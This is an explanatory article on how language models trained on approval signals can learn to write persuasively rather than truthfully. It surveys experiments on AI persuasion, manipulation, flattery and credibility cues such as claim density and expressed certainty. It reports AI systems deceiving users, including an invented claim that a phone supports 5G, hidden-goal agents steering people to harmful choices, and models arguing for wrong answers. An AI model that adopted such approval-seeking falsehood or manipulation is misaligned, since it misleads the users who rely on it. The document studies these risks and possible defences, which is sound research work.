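# Language models that write for trust instead of truth, and how to detect it

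## What it means to write for trust instead of truth

Companies that build language models usually refine them using some measure of how people respond to their text, such as ratings, votes between two answers, clicks, purchases or changes of opinion. These are all approval signals, meaning that they record a favourable response. Approval and accuracy often go together, since people generally like correct answers. When they don't, a model that learns from approval can become better at winning trust while its text becomes less true. Sellers and political campaigns sometimes want this result, but ordinary training can also produce it without anyone intending it.

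Suppose a shopper asks a store's chat assistant whether the cheapest phone on the page works on 5G networks. The assistant writes two answers. In the first, it tells the shopper that the phone probably doesn't, because the listing doesn't mention 5G, and suggests checking with the maker. In the second, it claims that the phone works on every major carrier's 5G network, with downloads fast enough for high-resolution video. The phone has no 5G, but the shopper can't see that and clicks on the second answer, which sounds better. The system records only that the shopper preferred it. After a few hundred thousand shoppers, the data will show that people like exact details and good news and dislike "probably", but it won't show which claims about the phones are true. Unless the data also includes returns and complaints, a system that learns only from it can't discover that the second answer was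 false.

### How a model learns what people like

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it until it is good at guessing the next word of a document from the words before. The model writes by guessing a word, adding it and guessing again. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a model trained this way learns to imitate what people write, including the many false things. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. It made these errors because it was good at predicting what people write, so a larger version of the same system would probably repeat them. But a model trained to predict text still keeps some connection to the truth. On a wide range of standardised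 tests, GPT-3's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy.

Developers and users can then steer the model in two ways. Prompting adds instructions or background to the text that the model continues, without changing the model itself. The other way is post-training, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes as the fine-tuning AI firms use to shape a model's behaviour after building it. The store could prompt its assistant to be upbeat, or train it to give upbeat answers by default.

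Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that matters most here, trains a model to produce text that people rate highly. Evans and colleagues describe it as a loop. The model receives a prompt and writes some text, occasionally trying a wording other than its current best guess. The text then receives a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward text more likely. The reward can come from paid raters or from what people do afterwards, such as buying the advertised product, clicking the headline or donating to the campaign.

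Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers commonly use a second model, called a reward model, to score new text in people's place. It learns from people's choices to predict which of two texts they would respond to better. A reward model trained on the phone shoppers' choices would give high scores to a confident yes, and very likely also to a confident yes about a laptop or a washing machine.

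RLHF can also push a model towards the truth, if raters check each statement against clear criteria and reliably mark down the false ones. But checking takes time, while anyone can tell at a glance whether a sentence is appealing. Evans and colleagues also considered who would be to blame. An operator who wants clicks may never realise that false headlines get more of them, and the model may have only a vague concept of falsehood. The researchers expected the operator to notice eventually, but to have little incentive to fix a system that was getting clicks.

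### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Some writers use the word only for respectable methods. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broad sense suits experiments better because it is much easier to measure how far an opinion moved than how it was moved. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that a person or AI system instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix rational and manipulative tactics, and that there may often be no clear line between them. Choosing which true facts to mention, for example, is often hard to classify as one or the other.

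Manipulation is influence that works by getting around a person's ability to weigh reasons, for example through deception or pressure. Philosophers have not settled on a definition, and any working definition will leave some cases in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each of these views has counterexamples. Nagging seems manipulative, yet it involves no trick and everyone notices it. Graphic warnings about smoking can influence people through their feelings without adding information, and they don't seem manipulative.

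Even clear cases can escape the people on the receiving end. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people talked over hypothetical decisions with one of three AI agents. The first had the job of serving the user's interests. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user to a worse option, and the third had the hidden goal plus a set of tactics from the psychological literature. In scenarios about emotional matters, such as resolving a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second agent and 41.5% with the third, against 12.8% with the neutral one. Yet 86.4% of participants found the second agent helpful, almost exactly the neutral agent's 87.1%. (The third got 75.6%.)

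Participants rated the first two agents almost the same, which suggests that user approval is a poor way to screen out manipulation. Adding psychological tactics to a hidden goal led to barely more harmful choices than the hidden goal alone. The participants had no money or friendships at stake, so the rates of harmful choices may not carry over to ordinary life.

In the usual philosophical sense, deceiving someone means causing them to believe something the speaker thinks is false. The philosopher Mahon holds that deceiving is always intentional and that the victim must acquire or keep the false belief. By contrast, the traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires only that a person make a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn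 out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery to mislead them about where his comrade is hiding, and the comrade happens to be there.

People can also deceive without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a true statement that is meant to mislead a "palter."

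All of this depends on what the speaker believes, and it is unclear what a language model believes, if it believes anything. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining a lie, for AI, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure to make it true. After enough rounds of training, the confident answer about the phone would count as a lie, whatever goes on inside the model.

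### Speech that is indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, from his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, describes writing for trust better than lying does. Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech that someone produces without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt describing the motive behind such speech as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". Some of what a bullshitter says will be true, by luck or because the truth happened to be convenient.

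In the shop example, a confident yes wins the shopper's approval whether or not the phone has 5G, so training on that approval doesn't make the model's answer depend on the facts. A liar's answer does depend on the facts, but in reverse. For text from a system that learns only from approval, Frankfurt's term is therefore more accurate than "lie" in its everyday sense.

In a 2024 article whose abstract Language Log reprinted, Hicks, Humphries and Slater made the broader claim that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. That probably goes too far, given how well GPT-3's confidence tracked its accuracy. Optimizing for approval is a more specific explanation of why models write for trust instead of truth.

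One objection is that indifference is a state of mind, and a program may not have one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report that Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense and attribute the bullshit to the designers' intent. Liang and colleagues instead ask what the system in effect prioritises and how it represents the facts internally. To measure this, they give a model a multiple-choice question, read off the probability it assigns to a statement being true, and compare that with what it claims to a user. The model is sincere if its claims follow the probabilities, lying if they reliably run the opposite way, and bullshitting if the two are only weakly related. The researchers found more bullshit in small models after RLHF. One can find the comparison useful even while doubting that these probabilities are beliefs.

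Liang and colleagues also sort the resulting text into types. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, and unverified claims are assertions without support. They illustrate paltering with an assistant that says an investment fund "has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out the high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid commitment, such as "studies suggest" or "may help in some cases". These categories are hard to apply consistently. When the researchers asked people to label examples, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

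### Trust, trustworthiness and the cues between them

Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a party that really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. This was arguably true of the phone shopper's trust, which was justified because someone who lists carriers and download speeds has usually looked them up. Approval signals record trust, so collecting more of them measures trust more precisely but still doesn't measure trustworthiness.

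The carriers and download speeds worked as credibility cues, features of wording that make readers more inclined to believe a text whether or not it is true. Plenty of true text is also specific, confident and well organised. People often manage impressions without manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which gives little rational basis for judging the person but would be odd to call manipulation.

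Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation one way or another, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality rate. But this doesn't excuse deliberately using the wording to manipulate a patient's choice.

It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, is accurate or evasive. When a company says its product "may help in some cases", the phrase is accurate if trials gave mixed results and evasive if the company has no evidence. To tell which, a reader has to know the facts, or know whether the writer would have used the same words if the facts were different.

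### Where the concern comes from

Two works from 2021 described most of this worry before chatbots were widely used. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman to argue that persuasion is unusually easy to train for. The task is short and feedback is cheap, because developers can pay people to chat with a system and then ask for their opinions. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Developers could also create a persuasive system unintentionally, since training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing misconceptions.

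Barnes put rough odds on three systems arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning:

- 15% for an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it might be lying.
- 30% for a companion that, after some months, sways about half of its users as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- 30% for an assistant that is reliable on everyday matters the user can check, so that about half of users also turn to it on questions they can't check.

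The assistant is the most relevant of the three, because the trust it earns on one kind of question carries over to another where nothing supports that trust. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have left people hard to manipulate, political canvassing had shown little or no effect, and the views people express right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do. Barnes judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing their own goals, but still recommended against fine-tuning models on naive customer feedback. The doubt about short conversations has held up least well. Simon cites a 2026 experiment in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at persuading people to give up money.

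*Truthful AI* similarly predicted that training on clicks could lead to "optimised falsehoods", perhaps without the developers knowing. Evans and colleagues focused mostly on a remedy, proposing that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. Certification bodies would assess systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements. The standard doesn't depend on why the system made the statement, so nobody has to argue about machine intentions. The confident "yes" about 5G would fail the standard because nothing in the listing supported it.

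They considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system must never contradict its own beliefs, but saw a loophole. If training rewards both a false statement and consistency with belief, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Their own standard also has a gap, because it permits palters, which mislead without stating anything false. To address this, they suggested follow-up questions, such as asking the system whether a trusted third party would judge its last answer misleading. They also worried that political interests might capture whatever body decides what is true, a risk that seems hard to eliminate by design.

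Barnes described one part of a process, and Evans and colleagues described another. The process starts with approval data, such as the shoppers' clicks. A person or a training algorithm finds patterns in the data, and a model generates new text with those patterns. Readers respond by believing the text, buying or voting, and their responses can become new approval data. Detection methods can look for signs of manipulation in the text or test whether the model's claims still change when the facts do. Defences can change what the training rewards, help readers check what they read, or put legal limits on the people who deploy the system.

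## Features of wording that make readers believe a text

The exact details that convinced the phone shopper are one kind of credibility cue. Researchers have studied several: the number of factual claims in a text, its length, and how certain, complex, fluent and warm it sounds. The evidence is strongest for the number of claims and for plain statements of certainty such as "I am sure", decent for length, and thin for the rest.

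These cues are hard to study separately because they usually occur together. A language model told to persuade tends to write longer messages than a person does, with more facts, harder words and fewer hedges. If readers believe the model more, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Claim density

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, is supported by the largest experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 0–100 scale, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was an AI model or a person, and the researchers didn't reveal which. A control group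 chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers counted only the change in ratings beyond that group's.

The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best 87 of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

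| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on its result in the experiment they took part in, while its other leads are based on its average over three experiments. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance.

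Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace erased its lead. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment therefore included a version of the AI that aimed for 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to correct its overall average. A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of 42 for the rest. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this version and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version.

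Software then extracted the checkable claims from the conversations and looked them up on the web. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as far, and the limited AI seemed more human to them.

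Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with human persuaders. The average number of claims in a group accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After controlling for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

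This is a good case for claim density, but it isn't proof. The limit changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims together, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The correlation has only 13 data points, each an average over hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the 0.89 doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why any one person changes their mind. The groups with more claims also had different writers and longer messages. The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 comes from the same 13 points, so it isn't strong evidence.

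One comparison fits the theory badly. The coached debaters made 1.6 extra claims, a 54% increase, for a total of four or five per conversation. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better than they did. Yet an increase from 12 claims to 37, which is not much larger in proportion, came with a gain of about four points. Either expert humans persuade more with each claim, or something else about them is also persuasive.

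However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when both were in the same analysis, and it also predicted differences in persuasiveness among the human persuaders. This has at least three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader, or readers might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation makes the number of claims a credibility cue in the strict sense, and the data can't distinguish between the three.

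Whatever made the claims persuasive, they didn't have to be true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A fact-heavy persuader can still be accurate. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

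Newer models may also produce more claims without being asked to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt from the 2025 *Science* study of persuasion training and reports 2.01 checkable claims per chatbot message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but nobody tested the two models side by side.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give away small amounts of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a canvasser. The AI, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

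Most of the persuasion wore off. When 2,782 participants rated the positions again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months later. The AI's rapid stream of claims kept at least as large a share of its effect as the slower human arguments did, even though psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much scrutiny to fade faster. The remaining 1.9 points is still small, and its importance probably depends on how often people have such conversations.

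### Length

Longer texts usually contain more claims, but length is not a reliable stand-in for claim density. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories, reports that prompting the AI to be as short as possible while still being persuasive roughly halved the number of words but cut the claims by only a third, so the short messages had more claims per word.

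*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how much people trust a model's answer. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some with a short one (24 to 34 words). Others had no explanation, only a sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was. Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least.

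Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong better, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure.

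Most participants weren't experts on the questions, and a specialist might have learned more from the longer explanations. The longer explanations also gave more reasons, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the claims either. It does show that a longer explanation can leave readers more confident without helping them judge whether that confidence is justified.

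In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve. More persuasive explanations of similar length made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

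Readers seem to want something that looks like a reason. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had an AI argue against the correct answer that each participant was most confident in. A bare statement that the other answer was correct changed people's minds 17% of the time, while a conversation with the AI did so 42% of the time. The bare statement could hardly have sounded more certain, which suggests that certainty without supporting material isn't very persuasive.

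### Expressed certainty

Besides hedges, linguists distinguish boosters such as "deeply", which strengthen a claim, and maximizers such as "completely", which push it to the extreme. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that maximizers might be part of what makes AI persuasive.

In an experiment with 1,242 people, quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. On each question, a persuader in a chat window argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Claude was more persuasive than humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for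 it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. When human persuaders argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell about half as much, to 62.4%. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was reliably more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). That comparison is weaker because it used the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

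To find out why Claude won, Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis. This method estimates how much Claude's messages differed from people's on a feature and how strongly that feature predicted compliance, then multiplies the two estimates. They tested five features together: word count, hedges, boosters, maximizers and emotional tone. Only maximizers had reliable results on both estimates. Claude used more of them, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. Claude also used fewer hedges, but hedges didn't predict compliance.

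Claude's use of maximizers (words such as "completely" and "absolutely") accounted for a small but reliable part of its overall lead, about 1.4 points of nearly 8. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. Nobody assigned persuaders to use more or fewer maximizers, so the words may just accompany some other persuasive quality of Claude's writing. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

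Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their AI persuaders used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did, and controlling for all three didn't reduce the AI's lead. The two studies had different models and very different humans. The quiz persuaders wrote about 14 words per question, while the debaters composed arguments about policy. Both findings about word use may therefore be correct. But the AI debaters were more persuasive than their human opponents while using fewer maximizers, which suggests that maximizers are not a main source of AI persuasion.

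Counting words can mislead because it ignores their context. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants explanations deliberately worded to sound unsure, one of which includes the phrase "not completely convinced". With a word list, "completely" would be counted as a sign of conviction.

Experiments that directly change the stated certainty show more clearly that an explicit statement of confidence is a powerful cue, even if scattered uses of "absolutely" and "totally" may not be. In the experiment on explanation length, Steyvers and colleagues also had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants' trust rose at each step, for all three models and both types of question. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers.

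Readers' trust in statements of certainty is useful if the statements are honest. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because people who doubt the model's answer still need to know a better one.

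The benefit of hedging depends on where the hedges go. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers, who knew the right answers, added hedges only where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the researchers instead used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 69% of them landed on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell less, from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. Where a hedge landed on a correct statement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

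By default, models hedge too rarely for hedges to help readers much in spotting wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers it examined. A hedge does carry some information, because 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but a reader who trusted the unhedged answers would still have been wrong 40% of the time.

### Complexity and fluency

Difficult wording and easy wording could each increase trust. Difficult vocabulary can make a writer seem expert. Text that is easy to take in can also feel truer, an effect psychologists call processing fluency.

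In the quiz experiments, the AI persuaders wrote more elaborately than the human ones. On a standard readability formula, Claude's messages required about eight years of schooling, DeepSeek's about seven and the humans' three and a half. About 26% of Claude's words counted as difficult, compared with 18% of the humans'. Liu and colleagues suggest that this style may signal expertise. That is plausible but untested, because they didn't include reading difficulty in the mediation analysis and the messages that were harder to read were also several times longer.

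Fluent prose used to take time and skill, so it was some evidence that the writer had also taken care over the content. Language models now produce it with almost no effort, which makes it much weaker evidence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "fluency trap" for people's continued trust in fluent text as if it still took effort to write. In an experiment with 81 participants, people gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

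That result shows that the participants couldn't spot the false text, but it doesn't by itself show that fluency misled them. They might have been just as bad at judging clumsily written falsehoods.

### Warmth

Warmth, meaning interest in the reader, sympathy or praise, seems to help persuasion less than facts do, at least between strangers. In the policy conversations, the human persuaders said they relied mostly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening in 71% of their chats. These chats were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

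Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. They also rated it higher on all 14 questions about persuasive techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. People who have just donated may well think better of whoever asked them to.

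The evidence for flattery is somewhat better. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations and checked a sample against human labels. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would win them over were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery was the only tactic in the first message that predicted success.

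The AI chose whom to flatter, so the flattery may not have caused the persuasion. The AI may have found more to praise in people who were already half persuaded. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion either. GPT-5, the model in the last experiment, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. It was still considerably more persuasive than human advisers.

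### When a persuasive text keeps being wrong

These cues would all matter less if readers learned to discount a source that misled them, and quiz takers did so to some extent. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. There was no reliable decline when it argued for the right answer.

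Liu and colleagues also found that compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Quiz takers may have been reacting to Claude's unreliability, or they may have tired of its style, since both AI models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did.

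Jones and colleagues tested this more directly and got a less comforting result. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participants, and the researchers recorded whether it persuaded them.

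When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right four times in a row won the last argument 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times in a row won 61% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the AI's record made almost no difference.

Participants had felt unsure about these questions. A further experiment randomly gave feedback to some of its 420 participants and ended with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, the reliable AI won 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable AI won 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, though that difference could be due to chance.

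The conflict with the quiz results may be smaller than it looks. A decline of 1.6 points per question adds up to about six points over five conversations, which would be hard to detect in groups of 35 to 50 people. The quiz takers also stood to lose money by believing a falsehood, unlike the participants in these experiments. Even so, people without feedback often rejected the AI's false claims on subjects they felt sure about, then trusted it on the next question. They seem to have treated each error as a disagreement about that one topic.

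Noticing the errors didn't always stop participants from accepting the AI's answers. Those who had received feedback on an AI that was always wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just accepted its last answer. They also thought honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead were almost equally likely explanations for its errors, although the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers.

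The AI had an advantage when arguing for true answers in some conditions. Across the four experiments, counting only conversations where its past record couldn't affect the result, it won 81% of arguments for true answers and 71% of those for false ones. Nearly all of the difference came from people who had been confident beforehand. The researchers estimated the advantage at about one percentage point for someone who had been 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone who had been 90% sure.

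People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. Confidence protected people mainly when they were right to begin with, but on these deliberately tricky questions, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

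## How language models find the wording that readers reward

Researchers usually study credibility cues by testing a guess, for instance that readers trust long answers. Anyone with enough records of readers' choices can also have software search them for cues that nobody had thought of. Early software counted words from fixed lists. Newer methods use a language model to suggest patterns, or to describe patterns that another program has found.

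### Pairs of texts and a recorded response

The data usually consists of pairs of texts on the same subject, with a record of which one got the better response. Keeping the subject the same matters because some subjects are more popular than others. A headline about a rescued dog might get more clicks than one about a tax treaty because of its subject alone, so comparing two headlines for the same dog story is a fairer test of wording.

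The news site Upworthy ran thousands of such tests, showing each visitor one of several headline-and-image packages at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released 32,487 of these experiments in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. They later discovered that the randomisation had probably failed for about six months, affecting up to 22% of the tests. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially, according to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024). Meta has similar data on advertisement clicks.

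Votes between chatbot answers are another source. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For arguments, researchers have used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

Like the phone shoppers' clicks, none of these records show which text was true.

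### Counting words from fixed lists

Before language models could help, researchers had to choose the features themselves. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) matched each successful ChangeMyView argument with the unsuccessful one under the same post that had the most similar vocabulary. They counted features such as words, links, hedges and positive words in each argument, and measured how much its vocabulary overlapped with the original post. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on 3,456 pairs to give each feature a weight, and tested it once on 807 later pairs.

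Length alone predicted the winning opening reply about 60% of the time, and measures of overlap with the original post did so 65% of the time. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post, perhaps because they raised new points, but more small words such as "the" and "of". They also had more links, more hedges and calmer language.

Many of these patterns came from length, since a longer reply has more of almost everything. To check, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Hedges then stopped predicting success, and positive words predicted failure instead of success. Links, calm language and the choice of different content words still predicted success. The cut removed the ends of the longer arguments, so a feature that failed this test could still matter in complete arguments.

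A word list can only reveal patterns in the words on it. If readers reward headlines about embarrassing situations, for example, no single word will show that.

### Asking a language model for hypotheses

A language model can read the pairs and suggest what the winners have in common. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows a model one pair at a time, along with the human vote, and asks for plain-English rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups near-identical rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the software keeps a short list of the rules that agree with the votes more often than they contradict them.

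To test a list of rules, the researchers gave it to a model and had the model predict votes on new pairs of answers. The list made little difference on ordinary votes, because GPT-4o already agreed with most people about which answer was better. So the researchers reversed every vote to simulate an audience with the opposite tastes. With rules drawn from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the new reversed votes, compared with 27% without the rules. With rules drawn from 324 pairs, it matched 61%, compared with 34% without them. The method can therefore find preferences that the model doesn't share, but GPT-4o still got more than a third of the votes wrong, and using more pairs didn't help.

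Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a model write reasons for choosing each option and condense them into 10 or 15 named scales, such as how private or public an action is. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), a system using these scales predicted people's new choices better than one using random scales. Letting participants correct the system's conclusions about them improved the predictions further. The method may suit chatbot answers less well, because the scales covered only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14–17% among dilemmas, films and wines.

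Language models can read only a limited number of examples at once, and they tend to propose obvious hypotheses. HypoGeniC, a 2024 method, asks a model for hypotheses, scores them on labelled examples, and asks for new ones based on the examples they got wrong. Movva, Peng and colleagues ran it on 20,000 restaurant reviews in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Its hypotheses predicted star ratings very well, but largely by restating the task. One of the best, that low-rated reviews express disappointment with the overall experience, would not help a restaurant improve.

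### Sparse autoencoders

Movva, Peng and colleagues avoid this problem with HypotheSAEs, a three-step method that finds the patterns first and uses a language model only to describe them.

The method starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers (1,536 each here) that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. People can't interpret the individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts each embedding into features and tries to rebuild the embedding from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings, but only a few features may be active for any one text. This limit tends to produce features that each correspond to a single idea, such as protests or cats.

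Next, a regression predicts the response from the features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until 20 features remain. A language model then reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference in a phrase. Another model checks candidate descriptions on 200 more texts to find the one that fits best.

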